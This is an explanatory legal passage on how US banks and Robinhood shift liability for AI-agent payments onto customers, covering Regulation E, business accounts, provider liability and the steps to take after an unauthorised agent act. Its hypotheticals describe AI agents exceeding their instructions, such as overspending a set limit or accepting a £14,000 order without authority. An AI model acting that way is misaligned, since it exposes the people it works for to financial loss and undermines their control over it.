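In October 2026, large American banks began to restrict outside AI agents' access to accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that both banks had joined JPMorgan Chase in doing so. Bank of America planned to keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

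Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against using these agents, and treats whatever an agent does with a customer's login as authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the login leaks to other people or agents, Citi treats what they do as authorised too. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi disclaims any duty to investigate the agent's authority.

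The section covers software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer. Read literally, that wording could include a password manager. The section does not cover AI tools that Citi provides.

Other banks have taken similar positions:

- **Citizens Bank** had a general rule before the autumn. In Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, as they stood in March 2026, customers who share a login are responsible for a third party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". The rule is subject to the agreement's provisions on unauthorised use.
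- **PNC** and Citizens both changed their terms on AI agents in the autumn, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. They followed JPMorgan and Bank of America.
- **Wells Fargo** told customers in November that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, as reported in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).
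- **Truist** will apply new terms from 14 January 2027. According to Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, agents may connect only by a method that the bank has approved, and it has not approved any. If a customer lets an agent in anyway, the bank may treat its instructions as authorised, subject to the law, until the customer changes the login or tells the bank to stop.

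These terms change little in the case of the $900 bicycle, because a consumer who hands over a card or login already bears most of the risk under Regulation E. Truist's version follows the regulation's notice rule quite closely.

Citi's term on leaked logins goes further. If a thief steals the login from the agent's provider and makes a transfer, the transfer looks unauthorised under Regulation E, because the customer never gave the thief the login. Citi makes an exception for applicable law where an agent errs or exceeds its authority, but does not repeat it in the sentence on leaks. The omission should not matter for a consumer, because a contract cannot waive the rights given by the federal statute behind Regulation E. A bank must also investigate any error that a consumer properly reports.

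Businesses have much less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For business accounts, Citi's agreement also overrides a banking resolution or power of attorney that gives someone narrower authority. If the board of an American furniture maker limited its purchasing manager to $10,000, that limit might therefore not bind the bank. The company would need to set the limit in the bank's own system.

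### Robinhood and the case for shared losses

Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers use AI agents but makes them bear the risk. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes Robinhood's agentic accounts, which keep the agent's money separate, let the customer set hard spending limits and include a button to turn the agent off. Under the terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Regulation E mostly does not apply to transfers made to buy or sell shares through a regulated broker, so it is less likely to override that term.

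Robinhood's approach is still fairer than a bare disclaimer, because the customer can limit the loss. If the bicycle buyer had put $300 in a separate account without an overdraft, the $900 payment would have failed.

Banks can reasonably argue that they cannot see what a customer told an agent. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at Truist, said at a conference covered by American Banker that he had built working agents in about ten minutes, and he doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. But most customers cannot inspect an agent either. The provider knows the most about how an agent fails and can do the most to prevent those failures. PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney argued at another conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

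Provider liability seems the best starting point when the customer set a clear limit and the agent ignored it. It is less convincing when the instruction was vague or the customer saw and approved the final price. It would also require a reliable record of the instruction, since a customer who regretted a purchase could otherwise claim to have set a lower limit.

Regulators have started to look at the banks' terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that they were considering whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers responsible. California is among them, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test existing consumer protection law and possibly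 lead to litigation. A ruling on terms like Citi's would be especially useful, because customers who read them may wrongly conclude that reporting a theft is pointless.

### What to do after an unauthorised act

Speed matters because a principal's position can get worse with each hour of delay. Anyone who discovers that an agent has acted without authority should:

1. **Stop the agent.** Pause it and any agents it has started, cancel their tokens and logins, and stop pending payments. Keep the logs and the original instructions, which may be the only evidence of what the agent was allowed to do.
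2. **Revoke the grant.** Record in writing what authority has ended and when. If the agent is still useful for other work, give it a new and narrower grant later.
3. **Notify the bank.** Tell it that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised, and separately report any that were not. Change the login as well.
4. **Notify the other third parties.** Tell the merchant concerned, any others who have dealt with the agent, and the provider.
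5. **Accept or disown the act.** Someone with the power to have done it should decide promptly about the whole transaction. Until then, nobody should use the goods.

In the oak example, the managing director might write: "Our AI agent accepted your offer of £14,000 on Tuesday without authority. We do not accept the contract. Please do not deliver the boards. The agent may no longer place orders for us." If the merchant has a good case on apparent authority, this letter will not end the contract, but it gives the merchant a chance to sell the boards elsewhere and reduce the loss.

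The director may instead decide that £14,000 is a good price and tell the merchant to deliver. The director should then state in the letter that the company accepts this order only, because a company that repeatedly accepts unauthorised orders without objection gives the merchant good reason to believe that the agent has authority to place the next one.
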